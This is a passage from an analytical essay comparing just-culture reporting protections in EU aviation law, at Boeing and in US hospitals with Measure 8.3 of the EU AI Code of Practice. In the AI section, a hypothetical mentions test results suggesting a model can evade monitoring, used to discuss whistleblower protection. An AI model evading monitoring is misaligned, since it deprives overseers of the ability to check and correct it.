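Protecting people named in reports also makes it easier to file one. An altitude error nearly always involves two pilots, and a captain who expected the first officer to get into trouble might not report it. However, the Regulation's preamble says that a first officer who also had a duty to report the event and intentionally failed to do so should lose the protection and face a penalty.

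Paragraph 9 has limits, however. It covers prejudice "on the basis of" the reported information, so an airline that learns of the same error from the flight recorder can argue that it is relying on the recorder, not the report. The Regulation covers contracted staff, but an airline can stop offering a freelance pilot work without explaining why, and the pilot may find it hard to prove that a report was the reason.

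### The two exceptions

Paragraph 10 removes these protections in two situations: wilful misconduct and extreme carelessness. To meet the second exception, the person must have shown both a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility. The conduct must also have caused foreseeable damage to people or property, or seriously compromised aviation safety.

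An ordinary slip falls well short of this standard, and ordinary negligence probably does too. The last part of the standard depends on the outcome, which Marx might object to, but this can only help the employee, because a bad outcome alone never removes the protection. It may occasionally protect someone who was reckless but lucky.

Deliberate shortcuts are harder to classify. Suppose a ground handler skips a required check because the flight is late and everyone on the shift does the same. The handler broke the rule on purpose but did not expect any harm. It is unclear whether this is wilful misconduct, because the Regulation does not define the term and uses a different one, "wilful violations", in its definition of just culture. The same gap makes the FAA's waiver unreliable for shortcuts.

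In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, Reason wrote that aviation organisations that had tried to distinguish culpable actions from blameless ones were judging only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If so, the exceptions should rarely apply. But the handler has to decide whether to report before knowing how the check will be judged.

### Internal rules and national complaints bodies

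Under paragraph 11, each company must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules describing how it will apply just culture. It doesn't need the representatives' agreement, so European staff have less say here than American pilots, whose union sits on the committee that judges ASAP reports. The Regulation also lets companies choose who decides whether one of the exceptions applies.

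Paragraph 12 requires each government to designate a body to which staff can complain if their employer breaks the rules. Nobody may penalise them for complaining. The body may also ask to see companies' internal rules before they take effect.

Luxembourg has an arrangement typical of small countries, which its Directorate of Civil Aviation describes in *Just Culture Body*. The body has three members, each with an alternate. Two come from the Directorate, which regulates aviation, and one from the transport ministry. An airline mechanic who lost a promotion after reporting a mistake would download a form and email it to the body. The members would examine the complaint in confidence, with outside experts if needed, and could then make recommendations to the Director of Civil Aviation and, where appropriate, the minister. They could not order the airline to do anything. They can also review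 an airline's just culture policy and recommend changes.

The Directorate argues that the body can be impartial because it sits outside the Directorate's hierarchy. That offers some reassurance, but a mechanic might still question the panel's impartiality because officials hold every seat and staff representatives have none. The page explaining the scheme may also put people off reporting. According to that page, protection is lost for "gross negligence or deliberate breach of the rules", which is a wider exception than wilful misconduct. The ground handler who skipped the check would probably conclude from this that reporting was unsafe.

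Britain has had an even simpler arrangement since leaving the EU. Under its version of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), staff take their complaints to the CAA, which also regulates their employer. They no longer have the right to inform the European Commission.

### The Commission's review

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) reviewed the Regulation five years after it took effect. It found that the EU was collecting more reports and that they were more complete. The central European database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. The total number of reports in the database grew from 1,125,264 at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 in 2019.

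The totals add up only if the three years in between averaged about 310,000, more than in 2019, or if governments were also uploading older files. The figures therefore don't show a steady rise. The bigger problem is that most governments did not separate mandatory from voluntary reports, so the Commission could not tell how much of the growth came from people choosing to report and how much from companies complying with a legal duty.

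Some authorities also told the Commission that processing reports took so much work that they had little time left to analyse them. Less analysis means less feedback for the people who report, and Reynard thought such feedback essential.

Just culture was the weakest part. All governments and most companies had procedures for removing names, but in small firms colleagues could often work out who was involved from the circumstances. The Commission could not establish whether every company had adopted internal rules. Eleven member states had not designated a complaints body, although the duty had applied since 2015. The Commission opened infringement cases against them, and all but one were still pending in November 2020. It also questioned other governments whose complaints bodies might have lacked the necessary powers.

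The Commission reports that accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation took effect. It says it could not separate the effect of reporting from the other factors that make flying safer, and concludes only that the Regulation probably contributed.

### What staff themselves think

Researchers also use questionnaires, because the number of reports filed does not show whether staff trust their employers. One of the earlier surveys, *Safety culture in Swedish air traffic control* (2007), drew on 391 respondents at one administrative and two operational units and was intended as a baseline before a large reorganisation. It predates the Regulation and covers one country, so it cannot show whether the law changed staff attitudes. Air traffic organisations across Europe have since adopted a common way of measuring safety culture, and LSE's *Measuring and improving safety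 culture in the aviation industry* credits this partly to the university's own research. A white paper on that programme, *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management*, warns that just culture is in European law but still needs "the right motivation, understanding and capability" inside each organisation.

Differences in who reports can also point to fear of reprisals. When Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, published the first results of its voluntary reporting scheme, most of the reports had come from pilots. FlightGlobal reported concern that controllers at some organisations were withholding reports because they feared legal action or reprisals from their employer.

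### Prosecutors and just culture

The Regulation gives reporters little protection from criminal prosecution. Its limit on legal proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", and people harmed in an accident can still sue. Van Dam wrote *Open reporting in civil aviation* for an EU advisory committee while the Regulation was being negotiated. The study explains that criminal law was left to national governments because they regard criminal justice as a core part of their sovereignty and the EU had no power over it in this field.

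Prosecutions can greatly reduce reporting even when nobody is punished. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to Moxon, reports from controllers then fell by 50%, probably the same drop that Dekker cites. The head of the Dutch air traffic service said that it was still suffering the consequences. Since the controllers were not punished, it was presumably the investigation and trial that frightened their colleagues.

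Italian courts were much harsher after the Linate collision, giving a controller and three administrators long prison sentences. FlightGlobal wrote that this "smacked of scapegoating" and would teach aviation staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

States have tried several ways of handling the conflict. Denmark put immunity into statute, and a 2020 bill before the Folketing proposed aligning the exemption from punishment with the EU rules and extending it to Danish aircraft those rules don't cover. Britain long relied on a promise by the Civil Aviation Authority not to prosecute. Such a promise depends on the law behind it, as New Zealand's regulator found. It tried to punish only recklessness, but aviation law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator told the Global Aviation Information Network that it could not fully convince people to trust its discretion until parliament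 changed the wording.

A third approach is to persuade prosecutors. In May 2012 the 39 states then represented on Eurocontrol's governing council, together with the EU, endorsed a model policy based on Dutch and British practice. Under it, prosecutors would bring aviation cases only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. No state has to adopt the policy, but Van Dam prefers it to more legislation because prosecutors in most countries have some discretion and may use that discretion differently once they understand how trials affect reporting. The Regulation adopts part of this approach by requiring aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how they will cooperate.

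Van Dam also holds that only a prosecutor or a court, not a chief pilot or control room supervisor, can draw the line between an honest mistake and a crime. This is true of criminal guilt, but it leaves staff exposed to two separate judgements. An airline might decide that a mechanic's error was honest, and a prosecutor might later call it gross negligence under national law. For this reason, people van Dam interviewed wanted companies to align their definitions of unacceptable behaviour with the criminal law.

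Dekker would object that courts are the worst place to judge such errors, and the Dutch figures support him. Van Dam answers that full immunity is politically impossible. Even Denmark's law supports this, because it kept gross negligence punishable and let prosecutors use other evidence. A more realistic aim may be to make prosecutions rare enough that staff stop expecting them. Parts of Europe had not achieved this by 2019, when controllers' associations and Switzerland's own air traffic company, skyguide, were protesting against convictions in the Swiss courts.

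## Boeing and US hospitals: what followed a written policy

Boeing and most US hospitals have adopted written just culture policies, and outsiders later examined how staff responded. At Boeing, an expert panel found in 2024 that employees distrusted a reporting portal the company had run for more than four years. A 2018 study found that nearly four in five US hospitals had adopted just culture, but found no sign that their staff felt less blamed for mistakes. Neither case was an experiment, so it is hard to tell what effect the policies had.

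### Boeing's safety policy and the Speak Up portal

The expert panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, recounts how Boeing adopted a safety management system (SMS). When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about requiring an SMS, Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". In 2015 Boeing promised, in a settlement with the FAA, to introduce an SMS in its airliner division. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing announced that it would extend the system to the whole company. The FAA accepted the airliner division's SMS in 2020. It was still voluntary, because 14 CFR Part 5 did not cover Boeing until 2024.

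In 2019 Boeing opened Speak Up, an online portal where employees can confidentially report concerns about product safety, workplace safety, production quality or ethics. Its safety management system policy refers explicitly to just culture, and its internal documents follow Reason's model of safety culture. That model includes reporting, just, flexible, learning and informed cultures. Boeing describes the informed culture mainly as employees completing their training. In its annual safety report, Boeing (2024) says it encourages employees to "report errors and mistakes" in an environment of trust.

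Some staff also had a stronger promise under an ASAP like the ones airlines run for pilots. Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA had set it up in Washington state, where Boeing assembles the 737. Not all other Boeing sites had one, so a mechanic's protection for an honest mistake could depend on which factory they worked in.

### The expert panel's findings

Congress ordered the review in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which it passed after the two crashes. It was particularly interested in delegation, in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. More than 1,000 people at Boeing do this work. They are supposed to act independently of the company, but the company pays them and decides their promotions, so they have more reason than most to worry about retaliation.

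The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, started work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. One team read more than 100 policies and procedures from the over 4,000 pages that Boeing supplied. Another analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. The panel also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees ranging from line workers to a board member.

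On paper, Boeing's procedures matched the ICAO and FAA requirements. But the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Many employees did not know about the safety culture programme or what it was for, and most of those interviewed had a poor understanding of just culture and reporting culture. The documents contributed to this. They spelled out the duties of people with SMS jobs but mostly left everyone else to infer theirs from general rules of conduct. Boeing also kept changing the documents. When it revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, it explained the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

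Employees also doubted that Speak Up would keep their identities secret. Boeing had described the portal as confidential, which normally means that somebody in the company knows who the reporter is. But the panel wrote that employees distrusted its "anonymity", and told Boeing to improve that anonymity and explain it better. Staff seem to have been unsure whether they had been promised confidentiality or anonymity. When American pilots report to NASA, it sends their names back to them, which gives them at least some evidence that their identities are protected.

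Many employees avoided the portal and told their managers about problems instead. This may work well with a good manager, but the panel could not confirm that Boeing recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. The concerns also did not always reach the SMS. Managers who set pay and disciplined employees might also have to investigate safety reports, sometimes from within their own chain of command. Some employees said this made them hesitate to report. Those who did report often never learned the outcome.

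The panel gave Boeing credit for moving the FAA's delegates into a separate organisation, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation. It thought some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and about whom to lay off first. Some delegates said that after they raised concerns about interference, their bosses had started treating them differently or given them assignments they had not asked for. Such retaliation is hard to prove, since a manager can usually give another reason for changing someone's assignment.

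The report has weaknesses as evidence. It usually says only that "many" or "some" employees held a view, so readers cannot tell how common the distrust was. It leaves out Boeing's documents because of confidentiality agreements. Boeing's lawyers briefed some interviewees beforehand, and several panel members felt that staff treated the interviews as an audit, which would tend to make them more guarded. The panel also questioned people during only one period. Trust may have been even lower before 2019, in which case Boeing's policy could have helped, but not enough.

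The FAA's expert panel made 53 recommendations, including an ASAP at every Boeing site and an investigation process independent enough for staff to trust. Boeing told Skift that it had taken "important steps" to encourage employees to share their views but that "there is more work to do" (*Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*). In a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 and said it was tracking the completion of each one. Boeing says in *Strengthening Safety & Quality* that, among other changes, it has strengthened Speak Up's confidentiality and now tells people the status and resolution of reports they file.

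### Speak Up reports after the door-plug accident

While the panel was finishing its report, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The plane, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, was at about 14,800 feet, climbing out of Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. The crew landed safely, and a flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

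According to Boeing's safety report, Speak Up reports then rose by more than 500% in January and February 2024 compared with the same months of 2023. Boeing vice president Lisa Fahl, quoted in SupplyChainBrain (2024), said those two months had produced as many reports as all of 2023. The two statements are consistent, since a 500% increase is a sixfold rise and two months is a sixth of a year.

Fahl attributed the increase to the company "continually encouraging" reports, and a spokesperson gave much the same explanation in Fox Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (2024). Boeing did not claim that employees had come to trust the portal. Staff may also have looked harder for defects after seeing photographs of a hole in an airliner. Their doubts about anonymity are unlikely to have disappeared, because the panel published its findings about those doubts at the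 end of February, after nearly all these reports had come in.

People were also taking their concerns to the FAA. Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) gives the FAA's count of whistleblower reports about Boeing as 126 between 5 January and the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, an increase of more than 25 times in the monthly rate. If new trust in Speak Up had been the main reason for the rise in internal reports, one would expect fewer people to go to the regulator. A frightening accident and heavy publicity explain both increases more easily.

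### What investigators and regulators found in 2025 and 2026

The NTSB announced its conclusions in June 2025. Its report, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, blames Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight in its procedure for removing parts, which is meant to ensure that workers record the parts they remove and put them back. It also blames the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with that procedure. Michigan Public (2025) reports that only one of the workers concerned had ever removed a door plug, and that this person was on holiday when colleagues removed and refitted the plug in September 2023.

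Better protection for reporters might not have prevented this accident. Workers can't report missing bolts unless they know the bolts are missing, and the NTSB found inadequate training rather than fear of reporting. But anyone on the team who realised later would have had to report their own mistake or a close colleague's. Non-retaliation does little for that worker, who needs error protection.

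According to AvGeekery, an aviation website, a long work stoppage at Boeing limited the investigators' survey of the factory's safety culture, and they could not establish whether pressure to keep the production line moving had contributed to the error. They did judge that Boeing's voluntary SMS had been immature at the time. The NTSB asked the FAA to convene another independent panel to review the airliner division's safety culture, and asked Boeing for a better way to find and analyse defects caused by human error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that board members also said everyone at Boeing should understand its safety plan as well as its executives do. The expert panel had complained of the same gap in understanding 16 months earlier.

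Boeing said it regretted the accident and would review the recommendations while continuing to make improvements. The FAA replied that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversaw Boeing and would continue its aggressive oversight until the company fixed its production problems.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with the FAA's delegates. *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (Shepardson, 2026) describes one incident in which a delegate decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and another Boeing employee pressed them to sign it off anyway so that the company could deliver it on schedule. Boeing paid the fine in full in January 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the company, had already called the fine inadequate because Boeing could easily absorb it as a cost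 of doing business.

After eight months of data showing consistent production quality, the FAA (2026) announced in July that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The decision is good evidence about the aircraft but only indirect evidence about reporting, because training and inspection can improve a factory's aircraft even if its staff still distrust the portal. According to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026), the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit in November of the FAA's own supervision of manufacturers and their suppliers.

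Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, seems to agree that a portal is not enough. Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) reports a speech in Montreal on 10 November in which he said that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports might get "disconnected", because difficult information usually comes out first on the factory floor. He said that people who feel heard, respected and protected will report "over and over and over again", and stressed the word "protected". The day before the speech, Boeing's airliner division had announced it would cut 5% of its workforce. The expert panel had named how staff are ranked for layoffs as one of the remaining ways to retaliate against the FAA's delegates, so Boeing's handling of these cuts will test its promise in practice.

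### How just culture spread through US hospitals

Hospitals had taken up just culture much earlier, and there are thousands of them, so researchers can compare those that adopted it with those that did not. In 2000, *To Err Is Human* called for voluntary systems for reporting medical errors. Marx's guide followed in 2001, and hospitals began to write its categories into their policies.

By about 2010, roughly 70% of hospitals that answered a Pennsylvania survey said they had at least partly implemented just culture, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a journal of the state's patient safety agency. The agency wanted to be sure the hospitals understood what just culture involved, so it ran a project with Outcome Engineering, Marx's consulting firm. The project tested whether hospitals expressed more commitment to just culture than they showed in their written policies and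 their treatment of staff who made mistakes.

Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having "Just Cultures?"* (2018) points out that a hospital's chief executive can endorse just culture and still fire people for errors that the system caused. Some hospitals have tried to bring their practices in line with the policy. One speaker in *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results*, a webinar from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), is a patient safety officer who helped bring just culture into a hospital system's personnel practices. ECRI had identified personnel departments as the place where such policies often fail.

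### Edwards's study of 270 hospitals

Marc Edwards, a doctor, tested whether adopting just culture had made a difference. Edwards sent a survey to 457 hospitals, mainly about clinical peer review, in which doctors examine the quality of one another's care. Of the 270 that replied, 211 had adopted just culture. Edwards then compared the answers with the hospitals' public quality ratings and with results from AHRQ's national survey, which asks hospital staff about safety culture.

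Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, found no improvement in "nonpunitive response to error", a survey measure of whether staff think mistakes will be held against them. Hospitals with just culture did not have better quality ratings either. Physician's Weekly (2018) adds that peer review worked no better in hospitals that had adopted just culture than in those that had not. It was somewhat better only in a group of 33 hospitals whose respondents said just culture had had a strongly positive effect, though the same person may have rated both too favorably.

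Edwards concluded that just culture was not sufficient to remove blame from hospitals. The results support this, but they don't show that just culture is useless. "Adopted" could mean anything from adding a page to the staff handbook to retraining managers over several years, and grouping these together would hide any benefit of the retraining. Only about 60 hospitals had not adopted it, which is a small comparison group. Hospitals with a bad record of blaming staff might also have been the most eager to adopt just culture. If so, they could have improved a good deal and still looked no better than the rest.

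### The national survey

AHRQ's survey has asked hospital staff about blame since 2004. *Composite-level Comparative Results* reports an early round in which nonpunitive response to error scored lowest of the 12 areas measured, averaging 43% positive answers across 381 hospitals. In 2018 it was still the lowest, at 47%. But individual hospitals' scores in the early round ranged from 14% to 69%, so some hospitals had evidently persuaded most of their staff that they would be treated fairly.

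The latest results look much better. *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, gives the 2024 score for response to error as 64%. The survey covered 284,036 respondents at 445 hospitals, with an average response rate of 52%. Over 80% of respondents said staff worked together as an effective team, so apparently many people get on well with their colleagues but still expect unfair treatment after a mistake.

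The 47% and 64% figures should not be read as a rise, because AHRQ introduced a new version of the survey in 2019. The new version has 10 areas instead of 12, and the area covering mistakes now also includes learning from errors and support for the staff involved. Hospitals also choose whether to submit their results, and AHRQ warns in its *SOPS Hospital Database* that those that do are not representative of all US hospitals. Staff may well feel less blamed than they did in 2018, but that can't be established from these figures.

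Like European airlines, hospitals cannot promise protection from prosecutors. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted the former nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide. She had given a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and had admitted the mistake. Paradiso (2022) writes in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses already feared being held individually responsible for system failures, and that managers now had to restore faith in just culture. A hospital's survey score may therefore fall because of a trial in another state, even if its own managers have treated everyone fairly.

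### Why well-led wards may report more errors

Counts of reported errors can mislead, though many hospitals would prefer them to surveys of what staff think. Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson showed why in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses gave their managers and teamwork higher ratings also had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors.

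Edmondson proposed that nurses in the well-led units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, so more of their errors came to light. To check this, a second researcher observed the units and interviewed staff without knowing the units' error rates or survey scores, and found more openness in the units with more detected errors. Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson arrived at the explanation only after seeing the unexpected result, but the second researcher's blind observations are a real check on it.

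A hospital manager who rewards wards for low error counts may therefore be rewarding silence. A ward with many reports isn't necessarily well led either, since it may just be making many mistakes. The count has to be compared with something that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report, such as a review of patients' charts. Similarly, a sixfold rise in Speak Up reports at Boeing could reflect more openness, more defects or only more publicity for the portal. The FAA's inspections and production data can help show whether defects increased, and a staff survey can help show whether employees became more open.

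Openness and safety can go together. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health workers' views in Australia and elsewhere, cites research in which hospitals with better safety culture had fewer adverse events (cases in which care harmed a patient). A well-led ward could record more errors because its nurses report them, yet harm fewer patients because it acts on those reports.

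### Restorative practice and training

Some hospitals have gone beyond sorting errors into categories and adopted restorative just culture, in which managers ask after an incident who has been hurt, including the staff involved, and what they need to recover. *Restorative Just Culture*, a paper on how to introduce this approach, criticises the flow charts that many hospitals use to decide culpability, because they typically lead to warnings and suspensions. It says that "being just cultured" can harm both staff and the organisation.

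The best-known example is Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in north-west England. After it adopted the restorative approach, it suspended and dismissed fewer people, staff reported more adverse events, and staff absence fell. *The last resort*, which describes a Welsh health board's similar effort to reduce needless disciplinary investigations, cites these results. They are more encouraging than Edwards's, plausibly because Mersey Care's employees could see that colleagues who made mistakes were keeping their jobs, which is more persuasive than a policy document.

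Even so, this compares one trust before and after a change, with no similar trust as a control. Reporting might have grown anyway, and Edmondson's finding is a reminder that more reports of adverse events could mean more adverse events. Fewer dismissals make the favourable reading more likely, but not certain.

The evidence on training is thinner. *The Association Between Organizational Culture and the Ability to Benefit* (2019) examined whether a hospital's existing culture affected what its staff gained from just culture training. It surveyed 172 carers and administrators at two hospitals, before the training and six weeks after it. Questionnaires can detect a change in attitudes, but they don't count reports, and six weeks is too short to show that people have formed a habit of reporting.

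Very few researchers have counted how many reports staff make after a hospital adopts a written policy. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review from September 2026, covers 44 studies of how hospitals treat staff after something goes wrong. None of them followed staff over time to see how often they reported incidents or near misses. A large hospital group could measure this fairly cheaply by changing its disciplinary practice on some wards a year before the others, then comparing the number of reports from each group of wards with the errors found in patients' charts.

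## The EU Code of Practice: Measure 8.3 on risk culture

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" under Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter. The measure gives seven examples of such a culture, one of which is that the company does not retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. None of the seven protects staff from punishment for mistakes they report, a protection that EU aviation law has provided since 2015.

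### The Code's legal standing

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. These duties are binding, and the Code offers developers one way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides its Safety and Security chapter into ten commitments, each with its own measures.

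The Code is voluntary and creates no new legal obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A company that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with Article 55. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If a signatory neglected its risk culture, the AI Office would presumably have to argue that the company had failed to manage systemic risk under Article 55, not merely that it had broken the Code.

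The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 include requesting information, demanding access to a model and ordering a recall. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

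As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the signatories may never build a model with systemic risk, so their number is a poor guide to how many companies the chapter affects. The drafters expected it to matter to between 5 and 15 companies at any time, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

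Some companies signed with reservations. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the company was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

### What signatories must do

Under Measure 8.3, signatories will promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to those risks.

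Measure 8.1 identifies these people. A board committee oversees the company's handling of systemic risk. Executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own work creates and delegate some of this responsibility to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well they do this and must not also run research or products. Auditors check the arrangements and report to the board. An engineer who runs safety tests may have none of these responsibilities. In that case, only the general duty to promote a healthy culture covers them.

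The wording of Measure 8.3 leaves companies a lot of freedom. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but each company has to work out what that means for its own culture. Measure 8.3 also lacks the presumption in Measure 8.1 that a company complies if it does everything on a list. Its seven items are "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or", so a company can fulfil the measure without satisfying all seven, but satisfying four or five would not guarantee compliance.

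Although the items in Measure 8.3, including non-retaliation, are only examples, they still matter as evidence of a healthy risk culture. The chapter's recitals, which guide its interpretation, call for companies and regulators to read each measure in light of its purpose of managing systemic risk. A company that fired a researcher for warning the AI Office could hardly claim to be promoting a healthy risk culture.

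### From leadership to reporting channels

The first item on the list is that leaders should set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff. They should also allow people to challenge decisions about systemic risk. At Boeing, senior managers' message about safety culture had not reached much of the workforce.

Under another item, staff who assess risks should have enough independence, and the right incentives, to give an unbiased view. An evaluator whose bonus depends on releasing a model by a certain date has a reason to overlook a worrying result, and Boeing's FAA delegates were in a similar position.

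The item on surveys is more demanding because the results must show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know which channels to use and understand the safety framework. The survey must be anonymous, which should make the answers more honest. But the chapter does not prescribe any questions or a passing score, and companies do not have to publish the results. American hospitals answer a common survey, whereas two AI developers could ask quite different questions and each report that most staff felt comfortable.

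The results might be poor at some developers. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), draws on interviews with current and former staff and contractors at AI companies. Many of them did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another said that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not state how many people it interviewed, and insiders with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the interviews show that such fears exist but not how common they are.

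The fifth item is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and that the company acts appropriately on their reports. This comes closest to a reporting culture in Reason's sense, because it depends on what people do. But the item does not mention errors or near misses, so a channel used only for complaints about other people's decisions would satisfy it.

It is also hard to say how many reports count as active use. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, which supports treating heavy use of a reporting channel as a good sign. However, the study does not prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits, because well-run firms may attract more reports and also face fewer lawsuits.

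The sixth item, the easiest to check, is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy once a year and makes the policy readily available, for instance on its website. A signatory could do this with an email and a link, but as at Boeing, staff may know about a reporting channel and still not trust it.

### Whom the non-retaliation item protects

The last of the seven items is a non-retaliation promise. It is more detailed than the others, and each part limits or extends the protection.

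It covers "any person" who obtained the information through work for the signatory. This includes employees, and should also include contractors and people who have since left. An outside specialist the company hired to test a model would probably be covered too. A customer who discovered a danger while using the model would not be, because customers do not work for the company.

The information must concern systemic risks from the signatory's models. The item would cover a researcher's report that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons and that the company is ignoring the test results, but not a complaint about unpaid overtime or inflated sales figures. Some cases are less clear, such as when a company skips a step in its safety framework. This might increase a systemic risk or might only be a paperwork failure, and the person reporting it may not be able to tell which.

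The item applies to people "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. It certainly covers a report to the AI Office. It less clearly covers a newspaper article, since "to competent authorities" could apply to both verbs. On that reading, "publishing" would add almost nothing, because people do not normally publish things to a regulator, so the item probably covers public disclosure as well. But a researcher who relied on this argument when speaking to a journalist would be taking a risk.

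The item does not mention reports made only inside the company. This is a serious omission because most people try their employer first. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that about three-quarters of the agency's whistleblower award recipients had first raised the matter internally. An engineer who warns a manager about a model has to rely on the other items, such as the freedom to challenge decisions, and none of those explicitly rules out retaliation.

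The person must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. They don't need proof, and they keep the protection if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose a researcher reports test results suggesting that a model can evade monitoring, and it later emerges that a software fault produced them. The researcher is protected if the belief was reasonable at the time, but someone who passed on a rumour without looking at the results might not be.

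The forbidden harms can be direct or indirect, and include dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. The reference to legal action could be particularly useful to people who have signed confidentiality agreements, since an employer might otherwise threaten to sue them. However, retaliation may be hard to prove, as at Boeing.

### An engineer who reports a botched test

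Suppose an engineer tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but accidentally runs it with a setting that makes it look less capable than it is. The company releases the model partly because of the result. A month later the engineer notices the mistake and tells the AI Office.

The disclosure concerns a systemic risk, and the engineer has good grounds for believing it, so the company should not punish the engineer for contacting the AI Office. But the company can still respond to the mistake. A manager could warn the engineer for careless testing, or mark the engineer down at the next review, and say that neither had anything to do with the disclosure. The item lists negative evaluations as a form of retaliation, but it only rules out those given because of the disclosure.

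In practice, punishment for the error is hard to separate from punishment for disclosing it, since the company learned of the error only because the engineer disclosed it. The AI Office might well suspect retaliation if the punishment was unusually severe, but the engineer cannot count on that, and has even less protection after telling only a manager. An airline mechanic in the EU would be better protected, because Article 16 of Regulation 376/2014 covers the error itself.

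The chapter's recitals state that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident to the AI Office. The chapter gives no similar assurance to engineers who tell their employer about an error.

This could weaken other parts of the chapter, because companies need information that only their staff may have. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and each assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. Near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk can trigger an earlier assessment. Some of these failures will appear in computer logs, but others, such as a check that someone forgot and later filled in from memory, will come to light only if the person responsible admits it.

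Measure 8.3 permits error protection but does not call for it. A signatory could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes that they report promptly, and it would have a good argument that this promotes a healthy risk culture.

### How non-retaliation became an example

The experts published three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025. The drafts contained firmer promises than the final text, but their provisions on non-retaliation and risk culture moved in opposite directions.

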